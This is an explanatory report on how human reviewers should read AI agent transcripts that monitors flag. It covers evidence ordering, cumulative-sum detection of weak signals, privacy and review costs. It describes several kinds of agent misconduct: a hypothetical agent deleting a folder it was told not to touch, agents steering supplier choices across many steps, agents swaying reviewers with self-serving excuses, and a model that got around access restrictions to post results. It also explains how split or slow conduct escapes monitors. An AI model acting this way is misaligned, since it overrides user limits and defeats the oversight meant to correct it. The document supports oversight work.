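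In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner first studies the print or sample from the crime scene and writes down what it shows. They then see the suspect's sample and must record any change to their first description. In a 2021 extension, Dror and Kukucka advised ordering information by its relevance, its objectivity and how strongly it could bias the examiner.

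People reviewing an agent's actions can borrow the method, but they can't sort relevant from irrelevant material the way a fingerprint examiner does. An examiner never needs to know that a suspect confessed, because the confession has nothing to do with whether two fingerprints match. For a reviewer, context such as the user's instructions often decides the case. Whether material biases the reviewer depends on the question being answered. The size of the loss, for example, is essential for judging harm but a distraction when judging whether the user had given permission.

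### The monitor's reason and the agent's excuse

A monitor usually gives a reason for its flag, and often a score. Both can act as an anchor, an early judgement that pulls later ones towards it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

An AI judge often gives the wrong reason for a correct flag. In *Counsel*, human annotators agreed with the best AI judge about the location of an error roughly 88% of the time, but accepted its explanation only about 65% of the time. So in nearly a quarter of cases, the judge found the right step but explained the error wrongly. A reviewer who starts from the explanation could spend 20 minutes on the wrong question. These figures may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because the annotators read its explanation while deciding whether it was correct.

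Scores can mislead in a different way, because a reviewer may read "suspicion: 94%" as a 94% chance that the agent did something wrong. The actual chance is almost certainly different. In the bottom row of the earlier table, for example, only 2% of the flags are real.

The agent's own prose can mislead a reviewer. A sentence such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier" sounds like evidence of permission, even if the user never approved anything. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's messages and the results of tool calls from the model that checks commands in Claude Code. That model receives only what the user wrote and what the agent tried to run. When Anthropic included the hidden material, the model did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped.

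This is fairly direct evidence that more material can make a verdict worse, although the judge was a model. Anthropic describes adding both kinds of material together, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from the agent's persuasion and how much from the extra length or the tool results. A version of the judge that was given still less, only the commands, missed the fewest violations but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

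Anthropic's choice would fail in the deleted-folder case. The checking model would receive the permission at step 9, the ban at step 57 and the delete command. It would not receive the listing at step 188, which shows that the folder held finance files, because the listing is a tool result. Anthropic accepts such losses partly because tool results can carry hostile instructions aimed at the model. Those instructions are less of a worry with a human reviewer, who should see the listing.

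Even without the agent's excuses, the checking model too readily concluded that the user had consented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as permission for more than the user had agreed to. Step 9 could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

Agents can sway people too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some might have chosen it anyway, so the agents may have persuaded fewer people than that figure suggests. But an agent under review has usually written a good deal about why its action was reasonable, and the reviewer has nobody arguing the opposite.

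### Evidence that a jury may not hear

American courts often keep slanted material from the jury. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. One danger is unfair prejudice, a tendency to make jurors decide on an improper basis, such as anger. Others include confusion, wasted time and needless repetition, so the rule covers overload as well as bias. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the value, the jury should hear the evidence in a close case.

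Rule 404 is stricter about character evidence. A prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's earlier thefts to argue that he is a thief and therefore probably committed this one. The thefts may be admissible for another purpose, such as showing that he knew how to open the safe or didn't take the money by accident.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the defendant was charged with possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, so that the jury would not learn that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The trial judge let the prosecutor present the details anyway. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because the admission proved everything the prosecutor needed without the risk that jurors would convict the defendant for being violent.

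For an agent, the equivalent of bad character evidence might be a note in the packet that this model often oversteps, or a list of its careless acts earlier in the run. A model's record is arguably better evidence than a person's, because every session runs the same model, and that is a good reason to use the record when deciding which flags to read first. But the record can't show whether a user gave permission in this particular run, and a reviewer who relied on it would hold violations from other sessions against the model even when it had done nothing wrong in this one.

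The exception for other purposes is just as useful. Suppose that at step 150 the agent had skipped a different folder and written that it contained finance files. That step would belong in the packet, because it would show that the agent knew about and understood the ban.

### Controlling the order

Excluding material can make an excerpt misleading, and whoever decides what to exclude could be biased or wrong.

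Courts need exclusion partly because a jury usually gives one verdict at the end and can't easily forget what it has heard. A reviewer can answer in stages, so a developer can delay slanted material without withholding it permanently. For most flagged actions, a sensible order would be:

1. Show the task, all the user's instructions up to the flagged action, the relevant commands and their results. The reviewer records what happened and whether it was within the mandate.
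2. Add the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting. The reviewer records what the agent seems to have known and intended.
3. Add the later steps, and have the reviewer judge the harm.
4. Reveal the monitor's reason and score, together with any model judge's verdict, in case they point to something the reviewer missed.

The reviewer could revise an earlier answer at any stage but would have to say which passage prompted the change. They would know from the start which step the monitor had flagged, so they would have some suspicion, but they would have to decide for themselves what was wrong with it.

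This approach has two drawbacks. People may defend a first answer because they have written it down, so the form should label that answer provisional and include "not enough to judge" as an option. The approach also takes longer, and the team with 60 flags a day and 20-minute cases has only four minutes to spare on each.

In the deleted-folder case, the reviewer should give a first verdict on whether the agent broke a limit before seeing step 230, which could bias them in either direction. The restored files make the deletion seem trivial, while the agent's admission of error may persuade the reviewer not to look for the permission at step 9. Neither changes what the user had allowed when the agent acted at step 212.

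The opening request and steps 9, 57, 188 and 212 are enough for the reviewer to find a breach. If they want to withdraw that finding after reading step 230, they have to give a reason other than that the files came back. If the agent says in step 230 what it had noticed in the listing, that could be a reason to revise the answer about what it knew, though it would still be the agent's own account.

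If the monitor flagged the message at step 230 itself, for example as a possible lie about restoring the files, that message has to move to the first stage. If the files might still be missing, somebody other than the reviewer should check at once, without waiting for a verdict.

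## Harm spread over many steps

Every method so far for choosing a review window starts from a flagged step. But some conduct is harmful only in total, and there may be no single step that deserves a flag. The reviewer would then see only ordinary work in a window around any one step.

Suppose a company has an agent compare suppliers for a contract, and the run takes 2,000 steps. Most are routine, such as opening a quote or converting a currency. In 40 of them the agent makes a small judgement, such as whether to excuse a late delivery or how to describe a warranty, and all 40 judgements favour the same supplier. A reviewer who saw only one would rightly clear it, because each is easy to defend. Together they suggest that the agent may have been steering the contract toward that supplier without telling anyone. A dependency slice that starts from one judgement would probably miss the others,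 because the description of the warranty doesn't depend on the decision about the late delivery.

### Adding up weak signals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a step points to harmful intent. It is the probability of the step if the agent has that intent, divided by its probability if the agent is honest. Suppose the supplier is good, and an honest agent would favour it in 70% of these judgements. An agent trying to steer the contract to that supplier would favour it in 94.5%. Each favourable judgement is then 1.35 times as likely if the agent has harmful intent as if it is honest, which is weak evidence.

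The example needs three more assumptions. A judgement comes every 50 steps. The routine steps are neutral, meaning they are equally likely whatever the agent intends. The signals are independent, so for an agent with a given intent, the outcome of one judgement doesn't affect the chances of the next.

Independent ratios multiply. It is easier to take the logarithm of each ratio and add, so the score of step t is its log-likelihood ratio:

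ℓₜ = ln (probability of step t under harmful intent ÷ probability of step t under honest intent)

A favourable judgement scores ln 1.35, or about 0.30. A neutral step scores 0, and a step that is likelier from an honest agent has a negative score. If S is the sum of the scores over the run, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of harmful intent after the evidence = odds before it × e^S

The table starts from odds of 1 to 10,000, or one harmful run for every 10,000 honest ones.

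| Favourable judgements counted | Sum of scores | Combined ratio | Odds of harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 1 to 7,400 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 4.5 | 1 to 2,200 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 404 | 1 to 25 |
| 31 | 9.30 | 11,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 40 | 12.00 | 163,000 | 16 to 1 |

A 20-step window holds at most one judgement, so it barely changes the odds. A window of 20 steps on either side would do no better. Reaching even odds would take 31 judgements, or about 1,500 consecutive steps.

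The final odds depend heavily on the assumed ratio. With a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.35, all 40 judgements would leave the odds at about 1 to 7, and with 1.5 the odds would exceed 1,000 to 1. Nobody can measure an agent's intent precisely enough to distinguish between these ratios. The odds depend just as much on whether the judgements are independent. If the 40 judgements fell into ten groups of four, and each group repeated one underlying decision, there would be only ten separate signals and the odds would be about 1 to 500.

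The sum also compares only two explanations. Suppose the user wrote at step 30 that they would prefer this supplier if the prices were close. An honest agent would then favour it nearly every time, so each ratio would fall to about 1 and the evidence against the agent would disappear. A high total is therefore a good reason to have a person review the run, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on it to decide whether the agent did wrong.

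### The cumulative-sum test

A plain sum works badly when an agent's conduct changes partway through. Suppose reassuring steps in the first half of a run lower the total to −5, and 40 signals in the second half add 12. The total ends at 7, below the 9.2 needed for even odds, because the earlier good conduct offset the later bad conduct.

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM. It doesn't let the total fall below zero:

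Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

The test raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold. In the changed run, the total would be 0 at the halfway point and 12 by the end. The last step at which the total was zero also estimates where the change began, which helps whoever collects the steps for a reviewer.

The floor at zero gives an honest run another chance to raise a false alarm each time the total returns to zero. It also means the total no longer converts directly into odds, so a developer has to set the threshold by checking how high the total gets in honest runs.

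*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies a version of this test to agents. The software learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, and scores each step by how far off the prediction was. It subtracts a small allowance from each score so that ordinary prediction errors don't build up, then adds the remainder to the running total. Dubey explains that slow drift keeps each step predictable from the one before, so a detector with a short memory never reaches its threshold.

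Across 1,002 runs with planted failures, the accumulating detector's lead over one without memory was larger when the run continued for longer after the failure began. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of that point, and 40 points higher when at least nine steps remained. The two detectors also differed in other ways, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.

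These failures included loops and loss of the original goal, which are easier to see in an agent's behaviour than a concealed preference. When an agent made up a figure, the running total did not rise. On an outside collection of unsafe runs, the detector found 51% of the runs in which agents used excessive privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. It would probably miss the biased supplier comparison, because the evidence is in what the agent wrote. The arithmetic can only add up signals that something has already identified, and identifying them here would require a model that can read the agent's judgements.

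*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of threshold by using the running likelihood ratio itself, without the floor at zero. If the ratio is correct, Ville's inequality guarantees that it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 during an honest run, however long the run is. More generally, it has at most a chance of α of ever reaching 1/α. A monitor can therefore check after every step and still keep the chance of a false alarm on an honest run within the chosen limit.

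In the supplier run, the ratio would pass 100 at the 16th judgement, around step 800. The odds of harmful intent would still be about 1 to 80, because so few runs are harmful.

In practice, step scores are rarely independent and nobody knows the true ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from the whole sequence of scores up to each step. They then take a separate set of good runs, record the highest estimate each one reaches, and set the threshold from those peaks. This takes at least 299 good runs for 95% confidence that false alarms stay under 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a threshold set from such data can catch more bad runs than the exact one, though an unlucky sample can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues were separating right answers from wrong ones. To detect harmful intent, a developer would also need examples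 of it, which are scarce.

### Setting the steps side by side

Evidence from across the transcript has to be combined before a person reviews the case. If each reviewer saw only one of the 40 windows, they would all clear the agent. A reviewer who read all 2,000 steps would have to remember dozens of unremarkable judgements and notice that they leaned the same way, and the experiments with full traces give little reason to expect reviewers to do this.

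The monitor should therefore flag the group of steps, and the review packet should show them side by side. For the supplier run, this could be a table with a row for each judgement, showing the step number, the agent's exact words, the evidence it had, and how it treated a rival in a similar position. A reviewer who sees that the agent excused one supplier's late delivery learns much more if the same row shows that it penalised another supplier for one.

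A list of only the suspicious steps would make almost any agent look guilty. The reviewer's packet should also include comparable judgements in which the agent chose differently, or state that a search found none. As in any other case, the reviewer should see the user's instructions from the start, but see the monitor's total only after recording an initial opinion.

Reviewers should remove a row if the record shows that the user asked for that particular judgement. Removing ten rows would lower the odds in the example from 16:1 to slightly less than even. But reviewers shouldn't remove a row just because an innocent explanation is possible. The ratio of 1.35 already allows for that, since it is based on the assumption that honest agents usually make the same choice.

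### How American law treats divided conduct

An appeals court made this mistake about innocent explanations in the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. v. Arvizu* (2002). One afternoon in 1998, sensors detected a vehicle on a remote Arizona road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, just as border patrol agents were changing shifts. Agent Clinton Stoddard drove out and saw a minivan. It slowed sharply as it approached, and the driver sat stiffly and didn't look at him. The knees of two children in the back were unusually high, as if their feet rested on cargo. The children then waved in an odd, mechanical way, on and off, for several minutes. The van turned off at the last place where it could avoid the checkpoint. Stoddard stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

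The appeals court had given no weight to observations that had an innocent explanation, such as slowing down at the sight of the police. In the terms of the example, it had rounded several ratios slightly above 1 down to 1. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis". It accepted that each fact could be innocent, but held that together they justified the stop.

The Court also observed that a driver who slows down and looks straight ahead might be unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway but unusual on a back road in Arizona. A step's likelihood ratio similarly depends on the job. An agent that opens hundreds of personnel files is doing routine work if the user asked for a payroll audit.

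*Arvizu* has two limits as a model for reviewers. It concerned reasonable suspicion, a standard well below "more likely than not", so it supports flagging a run on combined evidence but not condemning the agent on that evidence. Some of Stoddard's observations were also probably not independent. A driver nervous about the police might slow down, stiffen and look away, so counting these as three separate signals would overstate the evidence.

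The U.S. Supreme Court applied *Arvizu* again in April 2026, in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* A police officer answering a call about a suspicious vehicle at about 2 a.m. saw two people run from a car, whose driver then began reversing with a door still open. The local appeals court had set aside the call and the two people running, and found that the rest didn't justify a stop. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that the lower court had ignored the most revealing part of the encounter.

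Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that every readable analysis leaves facts out. She pointed out that the majority itself had omitted the make of the car and the colour of the runners' clothes. Her objection also applies to a packet of collected steps, because someone chose which steps to include. She also defended giving the call no weight, because an officer can't rely on a colleague's unsupported hunch. Likewise, a second monitor that merely repeats the first one's flag doesn't add another signal.

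Financial law deals with divided conduct more directly. US businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, according to The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to arrange transactions at "one or more" financial institutions to evade these reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence accompanies another federal crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The ban applies even to money from a lawful source, according to *§ 5324*, a lawyer's guide to the offence (Combs, 2026).

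However, the crime depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop earns has not broken the law, although the deposits could look the same as those of someone avoiding the reports. The total is a reason to ask about the depositor's purpose but can't prove what it was.

An agent can also exceed some limits over many steps, and a program can check for this without estimating any probabilities. Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 without approval and makes 12 payments of $450 to one seller. A monitor that checks each payment separately would pass them all, while one that adds them up would find a total of $5,400. A reviewer would then have to decide whether the limit applied to the total, and whether the agent split the purchase to avoid asking for approval or needed 12 separate things.

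Employment law distinguishes acts that are unlawful on their own from acts that are unlawful only when taken together. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak, alleged both individual acts of discrimination and a hostile workplace in which managers made racist jokes and used slurs. He had to file a complaint within 300 days of the conduct, but much of it was older than that.

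The Court held that each separate act of discrimination, such as a dismissal, has its own deadline. But a hostile workplace develops through repetition, and a single insult may not be unlawful alone. If one contributing act falls within the 300 days, a court may consider the entire period. It must first decide whether the acts belong to the same practice, weighing factors such as their frequency and severity. Employers can object if an employee's unreasonable delay has harmed their defence, and employees may use older separate acts as background evidence.

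A reviewer could divide a transcript along similar lines. Deleting a protected folder is a breach by itself and needs its own verdict. A slanted remark about a supplier should be judged together with other such remarks, so a reviewer who sees one flagged should read the rest, however early in the run they occurred. But unrelated lapses, such as an untidy file name and a slow reply, shouldn't count towards the total just because they are in the same transcript.

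### Conduct divided between sessions, accounts and agents

People who defend computer networks have long dealt with intruders who work slowly. A rule that counts failed logins per minute won't catch someone who makes a few attempts a day. Defenders can instead keep a running score for each source over weeks, or link events into chains and score each chain, much as *NoDoze* does with security alerts. They first have to choose what to keep a score for, such as a computer, an account or the system under attack.

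Agent developers face the same choice. If the 40 supplier judgements came from eight sessions with five in each, every session would end with odds of about 1 to 2,200. Only a score that carried over between sessions would reach 16 to 1. Developers could keep that score for each user, project or contract under discussion, but each option would catch only some of the conduct split across sessions.

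Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation whose organisers divided their work into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consumer fraud in which a company advertised its dating apps as fully human, while more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people on them in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Another operation in the same report used more than 3,500 accounts. CyberScoop's coverage of the report describes a lead agent that divided tasks among parallel sub-agents and kept a memory between sessions.

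People directed these operations, so the linked record can show serious wrongdoing even if the agents in many sessions did nothing they could have recognised as wrong. The reviewer needs to judge the operation and each agent separately. When a lead agent gives ten sub-agents harmless-looking tasks, its transcript may contain the plan, but the reviewer should hold the sub-agents responsible only for what they could have learned from their instructions and tool results.

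Combining sessions can also create false evidence. Ten sub-agents that received the same odd instruction may all run the same odd command. Counting each command separately and multiplying their ratios of 1.35 would give a combined ratio of 20, although the commands reflect only one decision. If 200 employees share an account, a score for that account combines the habits of people who have nothing to do with one another. The packet should therefore state why it links each session to the others. A shared lead agent or a shared target is better evidence of a link than similar wording.

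### Long honest runs collect signals too

An honest agent that works for long enough will do many things that look slightly suspicious. In the supplier example, it would favour the good supplier in about 28 of the 40 judgements. A monitor that counted only those 28 would compute a ratio of nearly 4,500 and put the odds that this honest agent intended harm at about 1 to 2.

Counting the other 12 judgements corrects this. A steering agent would go against its favourite only 5.5% of the time and an honest one 30% of the time, so each contrary judgement divides the odds of steering by about 5.5. Across all 40 judgements, the evidence favours honesty by roughly 155,000 to 1. Even two contrary judgements out of 40 would lower the odds of harmful intent from 16 to 1 to about 1 to 3.

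In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build this correction into a monitor that decides when to stop a failing run. One of its rules applies when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The evidence against the run grows at each step where the rule applies and shrinks a little at each step where it doesn't. The amounts depend on how often the rule applies in runs that need no intervention, so a run at that ordinary rate doesn't accumulate evidence merely by being long.

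In a test on coding tasks with a small model, the monitor wrongly stopped 13.64% of the runs it should have left alone. That error rate may be acceptable when the goal is to save computing costs. But if the monitor were used to flag harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs, reviewers would get more than 1,300 false alarms for every real case.

The ordinary rate also has to be measured on similar work. Dubey set a detector's threshold on one model and used it on another doing matched tasks. The detector gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs hardly better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model largely fixed the problem. A new model, a new set of tools or a different kind of task may each require a new sample of honest runs.

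### Searching until something matches

Someone who looks through 2,000 steps for a pattern will usually find one. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 patterns, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an honest run. If the patterns are independent, about 63% of honest runs will match at least one. A reviewer who sees only the match can't tell how many other patterns the monitor checked.

One correction is to make each test stricter. With a false-match rate of one in a million per pattern, the chance of any match in an honest run falls to about 0.1%. For likelihood ratios, a simple and cautious correction is to divide the ratio by the number of patterns searched. If the supplier pattern was one of 1,000 candidates, its ratio falls from 163,000 to 163, and the odds fall from 16:1 to about 1:60.

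It is better to choose the patterns before looking at the run, or to find them in one set of runs and test them on another. *Learn then Bet* searches many combinations of rules and warns that a combination which separates past runs well may not keep the same error rate on later ones. If an investigator finds a pattern only after starting to investigate a particular agent, they could look for it in that agent's later work or in unsearched parts of the transcript. The packet should include the number of patterns tried and whether anyone chose this one after seeing the steps.

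### The privacy cost of linking

To link sessions, a company has to keep records of what people did, and nearly all of those people will have done nothing wrong. If someone asks an agent about an illness on Monday and a divorce on Thursday, a file linking the two conversations reveals more than either one alone.

Anthropic argued in a 2026 report that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires information about accounts and institutions, and some data retention. The argument is plausible for that work, because an expert's question can look the same whatever its purpose. It is much weaker for everyday use, where the possible harm is smaller and the conversations are often more personal.

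The cumulative-sum test needs only the latest total, not the earlier text, so a company could store a number for each account and pattern, with references to the steps that raised it, and keep the transcripts locked. If the total passed the threshold, a reviewer could open those steps and the instructions that governed them, and leave the rest closed. But the total would amount to a suspicion score for a person, so the company should restrict who can see it and record each time someone opens the underlying text.

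Scores and transcripts should also expire. If a company deletes both after 30 days, it will never hold more than five signals from a pattern that produces one a week. In the supplier example, five signals leave the odds at about 1 to 2,200. Keeping records longer would catch slower patterns, but it would also expose more people's conversations to a leak or a curious employee. A company could reasonably keep records for a year when agents control payments or laboratory equipment, and for only a few days when they help people with personal letters.

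## Choosing and testing a rule for what reviewers see

A developer that has kept the records still needs a rule for how much of them a reviewer reads. The developer should also test the rule, because an excerpt that seems complete to the reviewer can lead to the wrong verdict.

### When a window is sufficient

A rule for choosing which part of the record reviewers see is sufficient if showing them the rest would change their verdicts less often than a rate the developer set in advance, such as 5%. Testing the rule takes many cases, because a single case can't show how often verdicts would change.

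The simplest way to measure flips is to record a reviewer's verdict on the window, then show them the rest of the transcript and ask again. But people tend to defend their first answer, so this may miss some flips. Giving the full transcript to a different reviewer avoids that problem, but two people can disagree even about identical material. The developer can measure this disagreement by giving some packets to two reviewers. If they disagree in 4% of cases, and reviewers who see the packet disagree with those who see the full transcript in 9%, the missing context accounts for roughly five percentage points of the disagreement.

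A low overall reversal rate can hide frequent errors in one type of verdict. Suppose reviewers clear 950 of 1,000 flagged agents and blame 50, but would reverse 10 of the clearances and 20 of the findings of blame after seeing the full record. Only 3% of all verdicts would be reversed, which is below a 5% limit, yet 40% of the findings of blame were wrong. The developer should therefore set a separate limit on reversals for each type of verdict. It should also count "not enough to judge" responses separately, since they contain no verdict to reverse.

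### What mistakes and reading time cost

A team may not be able to afford a sufficient window, and then it has to choose the best of several imperfect ones. It can compare them by adding up three costs per flagged case:

expected cost = (cost of false blame × its rate) + (cost of false clearance × its rate) + cost of reading time

The figures in the table are invented. Each minute of reading counts as a loss of 1, each false blame as a loss of 20, and each false clearance as a loss of 100 in one version and 2,000 in the other. The error rates are shares of all flagged cases. In the last row, two people each spend an hour on half of the transcript and then agree on a verdict.

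| What reviewers read | Minutes | False blame | False clearance | Total if a false clearance costs 100 | Total if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged step alone | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 27 | 407 |
| A selected packet | 8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | **19.6** | 209.6 |
| The full record, one person | 60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 80 | 422 |
| The full record, split between two people | 120 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 126 | **202** |

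The packet's first total consists of 1.6 for false blame, 10 for false clearance and 8 for reading. The packet has the lowest total as long as a false clearance counts for between 26 and about 1,870. Below that range the flagged step alone has a lower total, and above it the split reading does. The packet still gets 18% of cases wrong, so it would fail a test that allows 5% errors even where its total is the lowest.

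Having one person read everything is never the best option in the table, because the figures are based on the assumption that a lone reader misses a lot in a long record, as people did in the experiments on full traces. An hour is a reasonable allowance for such a reading. Data & Society describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. Reading that log alone takes 29 minutes at 250 words a minute.

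At the higher price, the split reading's total is only slightly lower than the packet's. If the split reading wrongly cleared 5% of cases instead of 4%, its total would rise to 222 and the packet's would again be lower. Splitting can also separate related steps, a weakness the table doesn't show. In the deleted-folder case, the ban at step 57 is in the first half and the listing at step 188 is in the second, so both readers need all of the user's instructions.

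Reviews should therefore be deeper when the possible harm is more severe. A deleted cache file calls for a packet at most, while an agent that may have sent out customers' records could justify two people and two hours. The developer should judge severity by what the action could have done, since the outcome may have been luck. The team with 60 flags a day and 24 hours of reading time could read an eight-minute packet for every case and have 16 hours left, enough for split readings of the eight most serious cases.

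The share of flags that are real violations also matters. A reviewer can't wrongly clear more violations than there are, so the table's rates make sense only if at least a fifth of the flags are real. If only 2% were real, clearing every flag unread would cost 2 per case at the lower price, which is less than the cost of reading the packet. At the higher price it would cost 40, and eight minutes of reading could easily save more than it costs. The formula also leaves out what a developer learns from a case. A fault found in one session may affect thousands of others, which is a reason to set the cost of a false clearance higher than the damage in that session.

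### The packet in reading order

A packet for an ordinary flagged action could have seven parts. The step numbers refer to the deleted folder.

1. The mandate and its limits, with the step number of each instruction: the opening request, the permission at step 9 and the ban at step 57.
2. The dependency slice, which adds the listing at step 188.
3. The flagged step and its tool result, step 212.
4. Passages from the opposed selector, each with a note of the false impression it corrects. Here the selector might add no passage and simply ask the reviewer to compare steps 57 and 188.
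5. Collected weak signals, if the monitor flagged a pattern, shown beside comparable steps where the agent behaved differently. This case has none.
6. A form for the first verdict, on what happened and whether it was within the mandate.
7. The aftermath: the restoration at step 230 and the tool result that confirms it.

The mandate comes first because it tells the reviewer what to look for in everything that follows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, and the model got around restrictions on outside access to do so. A slice traced back from the submission would lead to the benchmark's instructions and make the model look obedient. The reviewer needs the Slack-only instruction to see that the model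 broke a limit.

Reviewers should see the agent's stated reasoning only after they have given a first verdict. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on records of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. The monitors would have missed the most worrying incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When other sessions of the same model saw each tool result from that run without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. In this unusual case, showing less of the transcript corrected an error that showing more had encouraged, although the readers were models rather than people.

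The reviewer should be able to search the full record throughout. This weakens control over the order in which the reviewer sees things, since a search for "finance" could bring up the apology at step 230. The software can ask for confirmation before it opens anything later than the flagged action. It can also log the searches, which would show the developer what reviewers often look up and should perhaps be given from the start.

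### When to read more

A reviewer should ask for more of the transcript when a gap could change the verdict. For example, the agent may refer to an agreement that isn't in the packet, or a compaction summary may mention an approval without quoting the user. The two selectors may also disagree about what a passage means. In each case, the reviewer should first fetch the passage that would settle the question, which usually takes a minute or two.

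A full reading is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors to justify the extra time. Moving from the packet to the split reading adds 112 minutes. If a false clearance is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes of reviewer time, the extra reading has to reduce false clearances by about six percentage points to justify the added time. If a false clearance is only as bad as losing 100 minutes, even preventing every one would save an average of just 10 minutes per case. The best candidates for a full reading are serious cases that the reviewer is about to clear, because a clearance is harder to check than an accusation.

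"Not enough to judge" is the right answer when the reviewer has looked for the passage that would settle the case and it doesn't exist, or when the evidence still fits both verdicts. The reviewer should say what is missing and why. This answer shouldn't count as a clearance, and nobody should delay restoring files or tightening permissions because of it.

A developer can sometimes recover the missing evidence if it has kept raw transcripts as well as the monitor's flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting which disabled the filters also disabled their logging, so no flags reached a reviewer for nearly a year. But some of the raw transcripts survived. According to rud.is, Anthropic later scanned them with another model and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from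 its own adversarial testing.

### Appeals

The user, the team running the agent and anyone whose files or accounts it affected should all be able to appeal. The first two can be asked to identify the passage the packet left out or misrepresented. An outsider without access to the transcript can't do that, so they should only have to state a fact, such as "I approved this by email", and someone should then search for it. A new reviewer should then read the full record and reach a view before seeing the earlier verdict. Data & Society recommends that organisations using agents secure both access to the records of an incident and an independent review.

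Anthropic has published an example similar to a reversal on appeal, though nobody outside the company had to request it. On 30 July 2026, it described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of an exercise. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

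Anthropic had the transcripts both times. It changed its mind after studying the models' reasoning more closely, rerunning them from edited points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity. So giving a reviewer the whole transcript doesn't guarantee a final answer, especially about what a model knew or intended.

Preparing for outside review also helped. Anthropic had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their first search had missed, which included a fourth incident.

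### What AI developers publish about human review

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reported that in February 2026 its monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week from employees' use of its coding agent. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In February, people read roughly one in 500 flagged transcripts. By August the share had fallen to roughly one in 2,000, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the monitors had changed and covered more kinds of use.

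Monitors also differ in how much of a transcript they read. rud.is lists two kinds at Anthropic, one that reads only what the model wrote and one that also reads the prompt. The first kind can't see a permission unless the model repeats it. The second checks a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and a rule for what reviewers see can't help with runs that no monitor reads.

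Anthropic has tested its monitor much more than it has tested the human follow-up. In February the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts containing subtle attacks. It also caught all five real transcripts that researchers had edited to include harmful actions. But Anthropic had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehaving models. It expected them to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtler ones.

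Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. The flags concerned flawed training tasks, such as ones a model could pass by cheating, and some flawed tasks stayed in use longer as a result. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. It doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so outsiders can't calculate a false-clearance rate.

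OpenAI gives the first decision to the user. Its monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It reports no test of whether users made the right decision after a pause.

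### The missing experiment

None of these accounts compares the verdicts people reach from different parts of the same transcript. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning reviewers to windows of the transcript, planting cases with known answers, and having panels read the full record.

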